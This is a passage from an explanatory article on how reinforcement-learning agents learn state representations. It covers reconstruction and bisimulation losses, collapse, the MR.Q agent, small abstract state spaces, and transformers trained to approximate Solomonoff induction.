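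With reconstruction, a second network is trained to reproduce the observation from the vector, and the loss is the squared error summed over all pixels. This works before the agent has received any reward, but it goes against Hutter's principle. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a traffic light that covers 20 of them accounts for 0.2% of the terms in the loss, while clouds might account for a third. If the vector is too small to describe both, describing the clouds reduces the loss more than describing the traffic light.

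The last signal trains the distances between vectors to match bisimulation distances. If moves never fail, the target distance between two situations x and y under the same action is

d(x, y) = |rₓ − r_y| + γ · d(x′, y′)

where rₓ and r_y are the next rewards and x′ and y′ are the situations that follow. Clouds add nothing to this distance if they never affect a reward. But it can separate situations that are worth almost the same. Suppose a run ends with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. One step before the end the value is 1, and two steps before it is 0.9, yet the distance between them is 1.9. The next rewards differ by 1, and one step later one run has ended while the other is about to pay 1, which adds another 0.9.

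### Collapse

If the network gives every history the same vector, it predicts its next vector perfectly, so the self-prediction loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. The bisimulation loss is also zero for a constant vector as long as all rewards have been equal, as they are in the 30-move lock until it opens. Reconstruction rules out collapse, because one vector can't reproduce different images.

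Adding reward prediction helps prevent collapse if rewards vary. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) warns that collapse remains possible when rewards are sparse or the data cover only part of the environment. Contrastive methods instead pull the vectors of related observations together and push those of unrelated ones apart. HOMER's task of telling real transitions from fake ones is similar.

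Many agents compute the next vector with a frozen copy of the network, called a target network, which they periodically replace with the current network. Suppose the next vector is 1 and the network predicts 0.6. If gradient descent can change both numbers, it can reduce the error partly by lowering the 1, and repeating this across all the data draws the vectors together. With a frozen copy, it can change only the prediction. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because giving every input the same vector would still have zero loss. Fujimoto and colleagues add that training with a frozen copy is no longer guaranteed to settle on a fixed solution.

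### One agent for 118 tasks

Fujimoto and colleagues' agent, MR.Q, learns to represent states as vectors by predicting rewards and the next state's vector. An encoder turns the observation into a vector, and a second network combines that vector with the action. A linear function of the result predicts the reward, the next vector and whether the episode ends. The agent repeats this for a few steps, starting each prediction from the vector it predicted in the previous step, and adds up the errors. Separate networks learn the Q-values and the policy from these vectors without changing the encoder.

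A theorem motivates the design. If the Q-values are weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, their error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest prediction error, or 100 times when γ = 0.99. The prediction error is the error in the expected reward plus the largest weight times the error in the expected next vector. A network can't improve the bound just by shrinking its vectors, because it would need larger weights to produce the same Q-values.

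The working agent departs from the theorem in three ways. It uses a frozen copy, it predicts a vector for the next observation alone rather than for the next observation and action together, and its Q-values are not weighted sums.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with one set of settings on five simulated walking tasks, 28 control tasks with sensor readings as input, the same 28 tasks with images as input, and 57 Atari games. They ran each task ten times with different random seeds. MR.Q had the highest average score on both sets of control tasks and came slightly behind TD7, a specialised agent, on the walking tasks. On Atari, it beat three well-known agents that don't use a model, but scored lower than DreamerV3, which learns from simulated experience and has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q.

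The table shows how much the average score changed when the researchers altered the design. In the walking tasks, a value of 1 stands for the score of an older agent, TD3. In the control tasks it stands for the maximum of 1,000 points, and in Atari for a human player's score.

| Change to MR.Q | Walking | Control, sensors | Control, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder only through the Q-values | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
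| No frozen copy | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Undo all three departures from the theorem | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |

Predicting rewards and vectors clearly helped, but the version closest to the theorem did worst everywhere. The theorem was therefore useful for choosing losses, but it does not explain why the finished agent works.

MR.Q builds states from raw pixels, which Veness and colleagues had thought unrealistic for MC-AIXI-CTW. But Fujimoto and colleagues say MR.Q isn't equipped for environments that are hard to explore or whose observations aren't Markov. That excludes both the lock and the T-maze. A designer still has to make sure the input contains enough of the past.

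### Fewer states for larger tasks

A vector of several hundred numbers can distinguish far more histories than an agent will ever see. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine distinctions can hurt an agent that later faces a larger version of its training task. Their main example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. After each move, the agent learns only whether it has come closer to the goal. Training runs start within three steps of the goal, and the main test starts 50 steps away.

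The agent's state consists of its last k moves and observations. For each state, the researchers calculated how often each move would be best, given all the positions the agent could have reached in training. The agent draws its moves in those proportions, or moves at random if the state never occurred in training. It did best with k = 4. One or two steps of memory gave too little information about the goal's direction. Longer memories recorded so much of the exact route that, near the goal, the agent often met states it had never seen.

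Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a bound on the reward lost in the larger task. With m states and T training steps, one term is proportional to (m − 1)/(T + m − 1) and represents the risk of meeting unfamiliar states. For T = 1,000, this fraction is 0.008 with nine states and 0.5 with 1,001 states. Another term shrinks as m grows, because finer states describe the task more accurately. The calculation assumes that how often the agent visits each state is random and unrelated between training and testing, so it illustrates the trade-off, but a designer can't use it to choose the number of states.

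Mustakim and Lehnert's maps can merge more states than maps based on Q-values. In a long corridor with a reward at one end, every square has a different value, so a map that preserves Q-values keeps the squares apart. Mustakim and Lehnert weight each prediction error by how often the agent meets it. In a corridor of 100 squares, the agent takes the final step into the goal only once per run, so merging all the other squares causes a small average error. The average error must be small under the visits of both the best policy and the policy learned from the merged states.

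These results apply most directly to agents that look up their states in a table. A network might handle long histories better because it can treat an unfamiliar vector like a similar earlier one. Mustakim and Lehnert didn't train a network, and they leave for future work how to learn a small map from experience.

### Networks trained on random programs

AIXI avoids choosing φ by averaging over all programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's version of this average. They ran random programs on a universal machine and had the networks predict each next symbol of the output. The loss was the code length of the symbols under the networks' predictions.

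If training sequences come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the shortest expected code is the Bayesian mixture of those sources. When the sources are random programs, this mixture is Solomonoff's prior. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network must hold anything it learns about a new sequence in its internal state. That state plays the role of AIXI's belief about which program is running.

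Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the programs to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. Most random programs print nothing interesting, but a better sampling method raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that such sampling keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps a nonzero probability. They trained each network on 64 million sequences.

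They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees up to 24 symbols deep, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. Large transformers and large LSTMs matched it. No exact answer is available for sequences from the universal machine, but all the networks beat a loose bound calculated from the generating programs, which the networks never saw. Transformers trained on the output of random programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

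On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the likely cause is how the transformers encode positions. Context tree weighting works at any length, so a network that matches it in training hasn't necessarily learned the same general method.

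In simpler cases, researchers have examined the networks' internal states. The review describes LSTMs that learned to predict coin tosses as well as the exact Bayesian method, with internal states that corresponded to the numbers of heads and tails, the same counts that suffice in Van Roy's example. A transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Researchers hadn't specified what either kind of network should store. However, both learned from many separate sequences, whereas Hutter's agent has to find its map within a single history.

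### Small errors on average, large ones in rare environments

A trained network only approximates the ideal mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much this can increase the error. If the network's expected code is η bits longer than the mixture's over the whole sequence, its total squared error, averaged over environments according to their weights, is at most 0.69η higher. In a single environment of weight w, however, the error can grow by an amount of order η/w.

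They show this by making a good predictor worse where it hardly affects the average. Suppose a sequence's opening has a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million, and the predictor guesses at random for the next 10,485 bits. Each guess adds at most one bit to the code, but only when this opening occurs, so the expected code length grows by less than 0.01 bits. In an environment that always prints this sequence, the predictor makes every one of those guesses, for a total squared error of over 5,000. If the environment's weight in the exact mixture is also about 2^−20, the mixture's total error is at most 14.

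More training data from an important family of environments reduces the problem. If the family makes up a share λ of the training data, the approximation adds an average error of order η/λ within that family, however rare it was before. But a designer has to know which families matter. Also, when the network learns from finite data, the results cover only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, so they don't explain when a network will handle longer ones.

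Training on code length alone also omits the penalty that Hutter's Cost places on every parameter. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that a suitable penalty on the size of the weights would make up for this omission. As tasks become more complex, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the shortest possible two-part code. However, gradient descent may not find that network.

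Counting a model's parameters as part of its compressed output can greatly change how well it scores. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compresses images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for the PNG format. If its weights are counted, the total is 140 times the size of the one-gigabyte dataset. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that much smaller transformers can compete even when their weights are counted, but generally do poorly on kinds of data they weren't trained on. Adding the size of the whole model to the score for one gigabyte of data would therefore rule out the networks that transfer best. The model's size would matter much less if the same weights were used for many datasets.

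### From predicting to acting

A state that is good for predicting other people's actions can mislead an agent about its own. Suppose an expert in the betting game sees the coin and always wins, but the training data contain only the expert's bets and winnings. A network trained on these data learns to predict that a bet on heads always wins, because the expert bet on heads only when the coin showed heads. When the network bets on heads without seeing the coin, it predicts a win but wins only half the time.

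Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion and conclude that a network must also learn from the consequences of its own actions. The Adaptive Agent, a transformer-based system that acts in a simulated 3D world, does this. After training on a vast set of generated tasks, it can adapt to a new one within a handful of episodes, about as fast as a person, with only a reward signal to indicate what the task is. It keeps what it learns about the task in a memory of recent observations and rewards. People chose its architecture and training tasks, and gradient descent trained the network to turn that memory into a useful state. There is no theorem that shows how close the result comes to the best one.
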